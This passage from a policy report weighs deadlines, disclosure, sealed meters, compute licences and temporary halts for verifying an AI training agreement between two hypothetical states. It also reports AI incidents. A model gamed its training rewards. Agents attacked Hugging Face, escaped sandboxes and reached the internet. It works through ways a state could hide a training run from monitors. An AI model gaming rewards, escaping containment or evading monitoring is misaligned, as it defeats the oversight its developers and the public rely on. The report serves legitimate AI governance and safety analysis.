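Russia missed the 48-hour deadline and sent a letter a few hours later. Suspilne's *The Foreign Ministry explained why they do not consider Russia's letter* reports that Ukraine's foreign ministry refused to count it as a reply. The ministry said that the letter contained none of the information Ukraine had requested, made accusations against Ukraine, and included a note that it was unrelated to the Vienna Document procedure. Interfax's *Ukraine initiates joint session of OSCE Permanent Council, Security Cooperation Forum* reports that on 15 February the Russian spokeswoman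 Maria Zakharova said that Russia was conducting no significant activity that required notice, so the procedure did not apply and Russia would not attend any meetings.

Forty-four states met that week without Russia. They met again on 18 February, and the OSCE's *85th (Special) Joint Meeting of the Permanent Council and the Forum* (2022) records Ukraine's estimate that 126,500 to 150,000 Russian troops were near its borders or in Crimea. Russia did not attend that meeting either, and it invaded Ukraine six days later.

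A duty to explain would not have stopped a government that had decided on war. The procedure did make Russia's evasion plain within a week, although satellite images had already shown the build-up. A and B could avoid its weaknesses. Russia could judge for itself whether the procedure covered its activity, whereas A's meter reading would be compared with a number in the agreement. An inadequate answer also led only to meetings, which Russia could skip. Between A and B, a form with empty fields should count as not submitted, and the next step should begin on schedule.

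The same month, Latvia, Lithuania and Estonia used the procedure to ask Belarus about its joint exercise with Russia. Belarus took part, and Lithuania told the OSCE that it welcomed Belarus's willingness to engage in dialogue, in contrast to Russia's behaviour. Russian troops then entered Ukraine partly from Belarus. A reply that nobody can check may be no more useful than no reply, which is a reason to seal the logs beforehand and re-run some of the work.

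### Outbreaks and the 24-hour rule

The International Health Regulations bind nearly every country, and states have used them far more often than the Vienna Document's emergency procedure. *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* describes their three deadlines. National authorities have 48 hours to assess an event. If it may be an international emergency, they must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of the assessment. They must also answer within 24 hours when WHO asks them to verify a report from another source.

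The duty to answer WHO is closest to what A and B need, because no rival government has to ask. WHO scans about 60,000 pieces of information a month and picks out about 1,000 relevant signals (WHO, 2023). Some signals come from news reports and other informal sources, and WHO then writes to the country concerned. In 2025 it assessed 472 events and confirmed 396. The rest, about one in six, were false alarms, which is tolerable when a health ministry can deal with one in a few emails.

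Governments reported nearly 5,000 events through the system between 2007 and 2022, but many answer WHO's verification requests late. In 2018 WHO received replies within 24 hours to 39 per cent of its requests in the Americas and 67 per cent in Europe, according to WHO (2020). Ramakrishnan's *WHA79 Documents reveal fragmented nature of the WHO's Work in Health Emergencies* (2026) reports that WHO sent 255 requests worldwide in 2025 and received timely replies to 61 per cent of them. Ramakrishnan complains that WHO did not disclose whether the other hundred or so were ever answered. The regional and worldwide figures are not directly comparable, but nothing suggests that the delays are disappearing, and WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) noted them again for 2023.

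Deliberate concealment may explain only a small part of this. *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences* questioned the officials who handle these reports, and 5 per cent admitted that they had at some point decided against notifying WHO of a possible emergency. One reason was that the outbreak was local, and another was "maybe fear of its impact". Officials have an incentive to understate this, so the true share may be higher.

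Much of the delay in reporting comes before a national deadline starts to run. *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* attributes a delay of several weeks in the global response to COVID-19 to late local reporting of the first cases. If a provincial office reports late, the health ministry can meet its 24-hour deadline and the world will still hear too late. A and B should therefore have the deadline run from the meter reading, which both governments get at the same moment, rather than from when A became aware of the problem.

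The health record also suggests that the rule on silence should not be very strict. The Regulations set no penalty for a late answer. If missing the 24-hour deadline had automatically triggered an inspection, WHO would have sent about a hundred teams in 2025, probably mostly to understaffed ministries. A data centre can answer more easily than a ministry because its software can fill in most of the form from the logs. Even so, the agreement could allow one fixed extension, perhaps of 12 hours, in exchange for A opening the sealed summary in the meantime.

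### Incident reports under AI law

Some AI companies must already report safety incidents to governments by a deadline. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's emergency services office. Such incidents include some thefts of model weights and some cases in which people lose control of a model. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers must alert the authorities within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a deadline of about 72 hours, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a Forbes article that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy republished. The article suggests 72 hours as a common standard for all countries.

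The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

These laws would do little for B in the case of the 28 megawatts. None of them counts an unexplained power reading as an incident, or a secret training run in which no accident occurred. The company also decides whether an incident has happened, and the reporting period usually starts when it finds out. Even if a hidden run did count, a report on the fifteenth day would arrive three days after the run had passed the limit. If A's own government were behind the run, the company would be reporting to the government that was breaking the agreement.

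The laws are more relevant to danger indicators. If one of A's models escaped from its test environment, B would want to know quickly, and a company in A might already have told its own government. In principle, that government could pass on the report through the incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026.

In practice, the report would probably not get that far. Lee and Hedlin argue in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, a Project Syndicate column from autumn 2026, that companies in both countries do not currently supply the information such a channel needs. No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and the voluntary White House accord does not fill the gap. The administration's Super Intelligence Force is working on ways for the government to learn of breaches and attacks,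 but it is not a regulator, and someone else would have to make its recommendations enforceable.

Lee and Hedlin point out that China's government has wide powers over technology companies but divides supervision among several agencies, some of which lack technical skill. Many of the people with that skill work at research institutes that cannot demand access to a company's best models or internal records.

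A report filed under California or New York law would therefore have to reach the US federal government, which would then have to choose to share it with China. The federal government would have reasons not to, because a full account of how a model escaped may describe security holes that are still open. The two governments could avoid this problem by exchanging only the date, the type of incident and whether the danger has passed.

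The data-centre clause would work only if A's domestic law set a shorter deadline than A's promise to B. If A must give B an explanation within 24 hours, the operator might have to send its records to A's government within 12. The law would also have to make the operator keep the logs and seal them every day. No incident-reporting law in force or about to take effect does that.

### What the data give away

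Laws like these would still leave A reluctant to share anything. The arms control scholars Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this reluctance explains why arms control is rare. A state needs access to judge whether a rival is complying, but that access may also reveal weaknesses the state could exploit in a crisis or a war. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, applies their argument to AI in *Proving the Negative* (2026). His test case is an agreement much like the one between A and B, with declared training runs, a joint technical body and managed access.

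Disclosure is most difficult where permitted and forbidden work can happen in the same building. Missile silos are large, fixed and easy to recognise from outside. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may contain many trade secrets. Daley places AI data centres between the two. They are big and draw a lot of power, but the same chips may serve customers, researchers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. A monitor who only wants to know the size of a training run could also learn how quickly a state can mobilise its computing, where the bottlenecks are, and which sites do national-security work.

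Even summaries can reveal sensitive information. Daley expects that a series of them could show the timing of a laboratory's experiments, and that patterns of outages could show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival can combine this information with satellite images, job advertisements and published papers, and store it until it has better AI to analyse it. The disclosing party therefore has to guess what its rival's analysts will be able to work out in ten years.

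Under the clause between A and B, sending the raw meter readings to both governments would stop A from delaying disclosure, but it would also give B a continuous record of when A's site is busy. A sealed meter could instead compare the readings with the threshold internally and report only whether the site was above it. The detailed readings would stay private until a trigger required their release, with a cryptographic fingerprint to reveal any changes. B would then have to trust the meter's software as well as its seal. This seems a fair exchange if both sides helped write the software, but a fault could hide cheating for months.

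Daley's larger worry is that the problem feeds on itself. If A fears espionage, it restricts its data. B is then less certain that A is complying, and critics in B cite that doubt to demand more access, which makes A more fearful. He recalls that in early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but inspections were also a chance to spy. In his account, each side's number was a political judgement about how much doubt it could accept. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests.

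A trigger weakens this loop a little. Sites that stay under the line disclose nothing beyond their meter data, and after an alarm B can demand only what is on the list. But the parties have to negotiate the list, and a government that fears espionage will contest every item. The objection is strongest for whichever country is ahead. Daley accepts that a state which expects its lead to become decisive has no reason to take part in monitoring, and better-designed disclosure cannot change that.

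For states that do want an agreement, he proposes what he calls filterability. A monitoring channel should separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the channel collected, kept and passed on. Designers would have to measure how much information leaks when someone asks repeatedly or combines the answers with other data. The three steps for A's data centre are a crude attempt at this, relying mainly on the fixed question and the limit on re-runs.

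Current methods fall well short of what A would want. Daley cites work that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but calls it conjecture that the same could work for a whole monitoring regime against a hostile state. A zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else, can limit what one exchange reveals if its assumptions hold, but A must still decide how much remaining risk to accept. An agreement also doesn't prevent B's intelligence services from drawing conclusions from other sources.

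Daley wants joint technical tests before governments settle on their positions. Scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the nuclear test ban's monitoring system, and he thinks AI needs much shorter cycles. A and B could start with the daily fingerprints, which would take little effort to exchange. They could do this before agreeing on any trigger, since a fingerprint reveals nothing about the log behind it. If they later signed an agreement, and the operators had kept the files, each side could disclose records from before the signing, and the other could check them against the fingerprints it already held.

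## Automatic temporary halts

A could meet every disclosure deadline and still finish a hidden run, because its chips would keep running while the two governments exchanged files. The last deadline leaves only 17 hours to spare. A temporary halt, meaning a time-limited stop to specified AI work while someone explains an anomaly, would remove that time pressure. If the 20,000 chips stopped when the power trigger went off on day seven, the hidden run would stay at 60 per cent of the limit for as long as the halt lasted.

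Verifying a halt also reveals less than logs or inspections do. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026), a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, says that China cannot accept verification that gives third parties access to confidential model weights and training processes. A meter can confirm that a site has cut its power use without exposing either.

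### What stops and what keeps running

The narrowest halt covers one training run. It works when everyone knows which run is in question, for example because a re-run of A's log gave the wrong result. When a meter detects an unexplained 28 megawatts, nobody outside A's site can tell what is using the power, so the agreement would have to define the halt by its effect. A would have, say, six hours to bring the site back to the 35 megawatts that its declared work uses, and would have to keep it there. The site could go on answering customers' queries, and readings from the same meter could show whether A had complied.

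However, a power cap would not stop A if it were determined to cheat. A could stop serving customers and use all 25,000 chips that 35 megawatts can power for the hidden run, which would then finish in another 3.7 days. B could send the site ordinary customer queries to check whether the service still worked, but A might answer them from another data centre. Halting the whole cluster would stop the hidden run, but it would also cut off every customer who depends on the cluster.

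A halt on a class of work fits danger indicators better, because these concern what AI systems can do, and stopping work in one building would not help much. The halt might cover all training of models above a certain ability, or all use of AI to design better AI, while customer services and safety research continued.

The widest halt covers both sides' work. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes a similar scheme for companies. If a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses some of its work, the other developers do the same once they hear of it, and they all resume when they have met agreed safety conditions. Scholefield and colleagues, who include this scheme in their review, propose a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. That pause would start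 more slowly than an automatic one, because the institutes would first have to agree on what is unacceptable.

The length of a halt should depend on how long it takes to resolve the anomaly. On the slowest timetable in the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors need about eleven and a half days, plus travel, to go from notice to preliminary report, so 14 days would be a reasonable length for A and B.

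### Stopping a training run and starting it again

During training, the chips process a batch of data, calculate how each of the model's weights should change, make the changes and start on the next batch. To resume a run after stopping, a developer needs the current weights, some running averages that set the size of the next changes, and a record of how far the run has got through the data. Developers regularly save all this in files called a checkpoint, because something often breaks in a cluster of thousands of chips. For a model with a trillion weights, a checkpoint might take up 12 terabytes.

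Training can restart from the last checkpoint, so an abrupt stop loses only the work done since that save. If A saved every hour, it would lose at most 20,000 chip-hours. Developers sometimes go back much further on purpose. In February 2026 Anthropic, a leading US developer, discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The model had been finding ways to earn rewards without doing its tasks, so the company resumed from a checkpoint saved before the model had learned to do this.

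A could also use the checkpoint to evade the halt. Its twelve terabytes would fit on six of the $90 drives that Baker and colleagues describe, and A could continue the run on chips somewhere else. The halt should therefore apply to the run wherever it is, and A should have to give the monitoring body a cryptographic fingerprint of the checkpoint when the halt begins. A could then prove that it had resumed from the same point, but not that nobody had trained a copy during the halt.

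The most visible cost is idle chips. Cloud companies rented out H100s for roughly $2 to $4 an hour in 2025, depending on the provider and the contract. At $3, the cost of idling the 20,000 chips would be

20,000 × 24 × $3 = $1.44 million a day,

or about $20 million over 14 days. Stopping all 50,000 chips would cost $3.6 million a day, before counting any compensation to customers. Each dollar on the hourly price adds $480,000 a day to the smaller figure. The saving on electricity is trivial by comparison, perhaps $50,000 a day for 28 megawatts.

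These figures are upper limits on the cost of the hardware, because A could move the chips to permitted work. They are also small for a company that builds frontier models, which would probably worry more about its lead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling a six-week delay "very substantial" because US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If a company's lead were three months, a 14-day halt would use up about 15 per cent of it. A halt on both sides would leave the gap between them roughly the same, but it would let third countries catch up and could give the trailing side a reason to provoke a halt.

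### Licences that lapse

A can ignore an order to stop. B would see from the meters that the site had not complied, but the hidden run would continue while B decided what to do. The alternative is a halt by lapse, in which the chips stop working unless somebody keeps renewing their licence.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) builds a system around this idea, called the Compute Pause Button. One co-author, Joep Meindertsma, is from the campaign group PauseAI. The system is meant to allow a temporary halt to all training above a set amount of computation. The paper cites figures such as 10²⁵ FLOP for a run and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for a cluster's capacity, which is about twice the capacity of A's site.

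The proposed system has three parts and is expected to collapse if any one is missing. Hardware controls would limit what chips can do. Tracking would follow chips from the factory to the user and check the identity of anyone renting large amounts of computing. Laws would restrict exports and production, and would give someone the authority to impose a pause. The proposal compares the hardware controls to payroll tax, which employers withhold before the worker is paid, and inspections to a later audit.

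They prefer a compute threshold to tests of dangerous capabilities because tests can miss dangers nobody has thought of. But they would use broad capability tests to update the threshold. If a new model matched an older one's performance with less computation, an expert panel would lower the threshold.

Offline licensing is the mechanism closest to a trigger. Each chip is licensed for a set amount of computation, after which it shuts down or slows drastically until its operator obtains a new licence. The licence can arrive on a physical device, so this works even for chips with no internet connection. Intel already sells server processors with extra features that customers can pay to activate after purchase, which suggests that this kind of remote control is commercially practical.

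For A's site, the budget could be small enough that no run could cross the limit on one set of licences. Dividing 10²⁵ FLOP among 50,000 chips gives each chip 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, enough for about 4.7 days of heavy use. That budget would still be too large, because if A renewed its licences just before the trigger went off on day seven, the hidden run would continue for up to 4.7 days and come within about 20 minutes of passing the limit before the chips stopped. Licences for one day's heavy use would leave a comfortable margin, but the site would need a new set every day.

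Because the licences need frequent renewal, it matters who signs them. If B had to approve each one, it could shut down A's data centres by doing nothing, including any that hospitals and banks relied on. If A could sign them alone, it could keep renewing them and avoid the halt. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that approval could be automatic in normal times and that a national regulator or treaty body could withhold it when the risk was high. A and B could jointly build a machine that issued licences automatically unless a trigger was open. They would have to protect the machine from hackers and keep spare licences in case it broke down, and A might misuse the spares.

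The hardware does not yet exist in a form that two rivals could trust. The table gives the estimates that Al Ramiah and colleagues collected in June 2025, partly from Scher and Thiergart.

| Mechanism | Development time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Offline licences in firmware (the chip's built-in software) | Within a year | Tampering and forged licences |
| Caps on the links between chips | Under a year | Developers can increasingly train over slow links |
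| A sealed supervising processor that counts FLOP and stops the chip | Several years | Needs new or refitted chips; developers may split a run into smaller ones |
| Encryption that ties a finished model to approved chips | One to five years | Does not stop the developer itself from misusing the model |

The caps on links now look less useful than they did to Scher and Thiergart in 2024. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite DeepMind research in which training across many sites got similar results with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. If this also works for the largest models, a cap on outside traffic at A's site would offer little reassurance about the 28 megawatts.

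No government or chipmaker appears to have put licences of this kind into use by December 2026. In March, Wilkinson and colleagues were still calling for more investment in hardware controls, along with shutdown procedures and "circuit breakers" for AI that could be ready before a crisis. A state could order firmware licences fairly soon, and they might restrain an ordinary company, but a government that controls the building and employs good engineers could probably get round them. So for the next few years, a halt between A and B would have to be made by order, with meters and inspectors used to check that A obeyed.

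### Circuit breakers on stock exchanges

US stock exchanges introduced automatic trading halts after the crash of October 1987, and researchers have better data on stock exchange halts than on any other kind of automatic halt. Under the current rule, trading in all US shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close. It stops for another 15 minutes at 13 per cent, and for the rest of the day at 20 per cent. The two shorter halts do not apply from 3.25 pm. The halts take effect without a vote or a decision about whether the fall is justified.

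As the pandemic spread, the 7 per cent rule halted trading for 15 minutes on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020. Prices sometimes kept falling afterwards, and the index closed 12 per cent down on 16 March, but it never reached the second threshold. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended and seemed to have calmed the market without causing harm. The group was judging its members' own rule, and nobody can observe how those four days would have gone without it.

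China's experience with automatic trading halts was much worse. Its rule took effect at the start of January 2016 and required a 15-minute halt when the CSI 300 index fell 5 per cent and a closure for the day when it fell 7 per cent. The index crossed both thresholds on the first trading day, 4 January. On 7 January it fell 5 per cent within about a quarter of an hour of the opening, then reached 7 per cent a minute or two after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the rule that night, after four trading days.

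The regulator blamed a "magnet effect", in which people who fear being locked in hurry to sell before the halt and so bring it about. Other things were also pushing prices down that week, including a weakening currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. But the two thresholds were only two percentage points apart, compared with six in the United States, so after the first halt, anyone who wanted to sell that day knew they might have only minutes to do it. In New York in October 1997, prices had similarly reached the next threshold less than 25 minutes after trading resumed from a half-hour halt.

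Studies give the magnet effect some support. Using trading records from Taiwan, where individual shares had a daily price limit, Cho, Russell and colleagues found in 2003 that prices sped up as they approached the upper limit, but they found only weak evidence of this at the lower one. The model in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) predicts that a circuit breaker makes prices more volatile and more likely to reach its threshold. The US halts of 2020 are poor evidence either way. Three of the four came within six minutes of the opening, after bad news overnight, so traders had little time to rush to sell before a halt.

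### Would developers hurry?

A developer could also rush to finish before a halt, but it would need days or weeks and a great many chips, whereas a trader can sell in a second. If A expected a halt on day seven, it could put all 50,000 chips on the hidden run from the beginning and reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 4.7 days. The unexplained power draw would be 35 megawatts, which would set off the second trigger, at 4,000 megawatt-hours, after 4.8 days. A would finish about two hours before that, but its customers would have noticed that the service had stopped.

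A lower energy threshold would prevent this but cause more false alarms. A threshold of 2,500 megawatt-hours would catch the same run on the third day.

Rushing is more likely before a halt on a class of work, because a company could gain from it without cheating. Suppose the agreement halted all large training runs once AI systems were doing half of a developer's research. A company at 45 per cent would know that a halt was coming and would speed up its work. If the halt exempted runs already in progress, the company would start as many as it could. If the halt stopped those runs too, the company would try to finish its best run first, perhaps by cutting back on safety testing.

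The agreement could include a look-back rule to reduce the reward for rushing. The halt would also cover any model finished in the 60 days before the trigger, so its developer could not release it or use it for further research until the halt ended. Wide gaps between thresholds would also help, as the comparison between New York and China suggests. A and B might require extra reporting at 25 per cent and a halt only at 50. An unpredictable halt would give developers no reason to hurry, but it would be hard to write as a trigger.

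There is no direct evidence on whether AI developers would behave this way. The companies' pauses in the summer and autumn of 2026 mostly followed incidents that nobody had planned for.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026

Both companies chose to pause parts of their work during 2026, though no treaty required it. Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model is rewarded for doing tasks well. Anthropic's last pause affected pretraining, the earlier and usually larger stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data.

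| Company and time | What stopped | How long | What restarted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to the tasks used in RL training | About a month | A rebuilt review process, with new certification for every repaired task |
| OpenAI, summer | RL training of its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements in place |
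| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk RL tasks on unreleased models | Several weeks | A new automatic monitor; some tasks awaited manual review |
| OpenAI, September | RL training and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | Fixes for the escape routes that test agents had found |
| Anthropic, November | The start of pretraining for its next model | At least six weeks | Anthropic's own judgement that security and alignment are good enough |

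OpenAI's summer pause followed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then reviewed each job to decide which could safely resume. Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued while the largest run was paused, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the company restarted the large run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs a few days later.

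In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped again. This time, before restarting, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and resumed on 1 October.

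These cases show that a large developer can halt one kind of work, keep the rest of its business running, and resume the halted work within weeks. They also suggest what a halt costs. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that its new monitoring needed roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the work it monitored. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that the pauses fell far short of what PauseAI means by a pause. It also includes a guess that Anthropic's halt to risky RL tasks was much more expensive than its halt to cybersecurity tests.

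OpenAI also adopted a rule in August that works much like a trigger. When its monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so a pause doesn't require proof that the model did anything wrong. Anthropic's monitor for its cybersecurity tests goes further by blocking a suspect action, ending the task and alerting a person. Each of these halts covers a small piece of work, so a false alarm disrupts little.

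Anthropic's rule of November 2026 is closer to a halt on a class of work. After training each new frontier model, the company will wait 14 days before using it to help build more capable ones, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. The trigger is clear and the wait has a fixed length, so two governments could copy the rule quite easily. The exemption for safety work would be harder to copy because it relies on the company to decide which research counts as safety.

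The pauses do not show whether a rival could rely on them. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on techtrenches.dev, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the day it begins. The post does accept that something was delayed, because the company reported a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk. Pretraining on a large cluster uses a lot of power, so a sealed power meter could answer much of the objection. Similarly, The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had not verified OpenAI's fixes to the weaknesses they found in an earlier review.

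Companies can also withdraw a promise to pause. Anthropic had committed to pausing training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but it rolled back that commitment in February 2026 (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It then paused several times anyway. Amodei still thinks stopping AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he argues instead for laws that would slow frontier development.

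### How a halt ends

The simplest rule is to end a halt after a fixed time. Trading resumes after 15 minutes whether or not anyone has explained the fall in prices, and Anthropic's wait ends after 14 days. The accused state knows when it signs how long a halt can last, and its rival cannot prolong it. But if the accused state has something to hide, it need only stall until the halt ends.

Under a clearance rule, work resumes when the monitoring body is satisfied. OpenAI cleared its research jobs this way in August, and Anthropic had its staff recertify every repaired training task. The result then depends on who does the clearing. Anthropic admits that its own reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so faulty tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. International inspectors would probably err in the other direction, because they would be blamed for a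 forbidden model but not for A's idle chips.

Clearance works best when the halt has a narrow cause. The monitoring body can decide whether logs account for 28 megawatts much more easily than whether a class of models has become safe. Scholefield and colleagues report that Miotti and Wasil want developers to supply positive evidence of safety, but also quote the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that tests cannot currently give confident assurance that a system is safe. A halt that lasted until someone proved safety might therefore never end. OpenAI's condition in September was more practical, because its engineers could find and close the escape routes.

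Requiring a vote to extend the halt has the same weakness as requiring a vote on inspections. In a council of two, A would veto any extension, so the halt would in effect expire on a fixed date.

A and B could avoid most of this by making the length of the halt depend on A's conduct. The halt on the 20,000 chips would last at most 14 days and end early if the neutral re-run accounted for the power, but it would be extended by seven days, without a vote, each time A missed a deadline for disclosure or access. An honest operator could resume work on day 11, four days after the trigger, having lost about $6 million in chip time. A state that refused to cooperate would lose about $10 million a week.

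When a halt stops work on both sides, whichever side restarts first gains an advantage, so the two governments should agree on a common restart time and let each other's meters confirm it. If only one side has met the conditions for restarting by then, that side should be allowed to resume work. Otherwise, either side could prolong the halt by leaving a fault unrepaired.

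## How much time triggers save, and what happens when a state refuses

The case for attaching logs, inspectors and halts to a trigger is an argument about speed. It has four premises:

- Most of the delay in a compliance dispute comes from governments deciding what to do, not from detecting the anomaly.
- A trigger removes that decision.
- The time saved is long enough to matter, given how fast AI work moves.
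- The monitored party does what the trigger requires.

All four hold in the simple version of A's case, where a sealed meter detects the 28 megawatts within a week and A cooperates. They are much less likely to hold if the site is hidden or the government refuses to comply.

### Deciding and detecting

The dispute over Iran's nuclear programme supports the claim that deciding takes longest. The three European governments that triggered snapback in 2025 believed Iran had been in breach for six years, but the procedure itself took 30 days.

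The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran also set a time limit for access to suspicious sites. If the IAEA had a concern about an undeclared site, it first asked Iran for an explanation. If the explanation was unsatisfactory, the IAEA could request access, and the two sides then had 14 days to agree on how to resolve the concern. If they failed, a joint commission of the deal's eight parties had seven days to advise on what Iran should do, by consensus or by at least five votes. Iran then had three days to do it. The limit was therefore 24 days, not counting the time spent on explanations.

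The voting rule mattered as much as the deadlines. The United States, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the European Union together had exactly the five votes needed to overrule Iran, even if Russia and China sided with it. After the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, the other four would have needed Russia or China to vote with them.

Nobody appears to have used the 24-day procedure. In January 2020 the IAEA instead asked to visit two undeclared sites under the Additional Protocol. Iran refused, and inspectors did not get in until late August and September.

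Critics of the deal said 24 days would let Iran clean up a site. American officials replied that uranium traces survive weeks of scrubbing. In an AI agreement, sealed logs would have to preserve the evidence during such a delay.

Governments that do not want to request a challenge inspection can use a slower route under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*. A state can ask the Executive Council to obtain an explanation from another state. The Council has up to 24 hours to pass on the request, the other state has up to ten days to answer, and the Council has another 24 hours to return the answer. If the answer is inadequate, the requesting state can ask for a further explanation, with help from a group of experts, and then for a special session of the Council. If the matter is unresolved after 60 days, the state can ask for a special session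 of all the members. None of these steps obliges the suspected state to let anyone in.

A trigger could remove most of those days, but it could not shorten the time before anyone notices a problem, which may be the longest stage if the site is secret. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 1.4 megawatts, roughly what a hospital might use, and would have no treaty meter attached. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation adopted today, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Until then, B might need months to find an undeclared site.

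### Deadlines and training runs

Whether a deadline is short enough depends on the size of the cluster. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the limit between A and B. Suppose a hidden cluster gets 35 per cent of its chips' theoretical maximum. That is lower than the half assumed for A's site, because the operator of a secret cluster would probably have worse equipment and fewer people to tune it. With 1,000 H100-equivalents the run would take

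10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35) ≈ 2.9 million seconds,

or about 33 days. A cluster of 10,000 would take 3.3 days, and one of 100,000 about eight hours.

The table compares these times with five deadlines. The last three columns show how long B could take to notice the run and still have the deadline expire before the run reached the limit.

| Procedure | Deadline | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
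|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft AI treaty: admit inspectors | 24 hours | 32 days | 2.3 days | Too late |
| Draft AI treaty: explain a concern | 5 days | 28 days | Too late | Too late |
| Chemical Weapons Convention: explain a concern | 10 days | 23 days | Too late | Too late |
| Iran deal: give access | 24 days | 9 days | Too late | Too late |
| Snapback: UN sanctions return | 30 days | 3 days | Too late | Too late |

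The table makes several of these procedures look better than they are. Only two end with inspectors on the site. The draft treaty's 24 hours start when its council calls for the inspection, and the United States or China could veto an inspection of itself. The 24-hour figure would be realistic if a trigger started the 24 hours without a vote.

Even 24 hours is enough for a large cluster to do a substantial amount of training. In one day, 1,000 chips would perform 3 × 10²² FLOP, which is 3 per cent of the banned level but already three times the level at which the draft treaty requires inspectors to approve a run in advance. In the same time, 10,000 chips would perform 3 × 10²³ FLOP. That is three times what the draft lets anyone use for further training of a model that existed before the treaty, so a state could substantially improve an existing model while the inspectors were travelling.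 About 33,000 chips could complete a forbidden run from scratch in a day, and 100,000 could complete three.

The draft treaty restricts what can leave the site in those 24 hours. Officials may watch the site and search people as well as vehicles as they leave, which goes further than the chemical weapons rules. But someone could still send a finished model out over the network.

The fastest clusters are also the easiest to find. Scher and colleagues think that a site with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents is hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably locate sites of around 10,000. They are unsure about sites of 1,000 and expect finding those below 100 to be quite difficult. So B would probably know about any cluster that could beat a 24-hour deadline, and the agreement could put meters and inspectors there from the start. No deadline for admitting inspectors would be short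 enough at such a site, so B would rely on a halt or on approving runs before they start.

That reassurance no longer holds if a state can spread a run over many small sites. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that it can, with little loss of efficiency. Ten hidden sites of 1,000 chips each would then finish in 3.3 days, as fast as a single cluster of 10,000 chips, but B would have to find ten sites, each of them well hidden.

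The estimate of 35 per cent may also be too low, which would leave the verifier less time. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips run at 50 per cent of their maximum and use 8-bit numbers, which let an H100 do twice as many operations as the usual 16-bit numbers. The run would then take under 12 days on 1,000 chips and 28 hours on 10,000. For the 1,000-chip run, snapback and the Iran deal's procedure would be too late even if B noticed it in the first minute, and the Chemical Weapons Convention's ten days would leave less than two days for detection.

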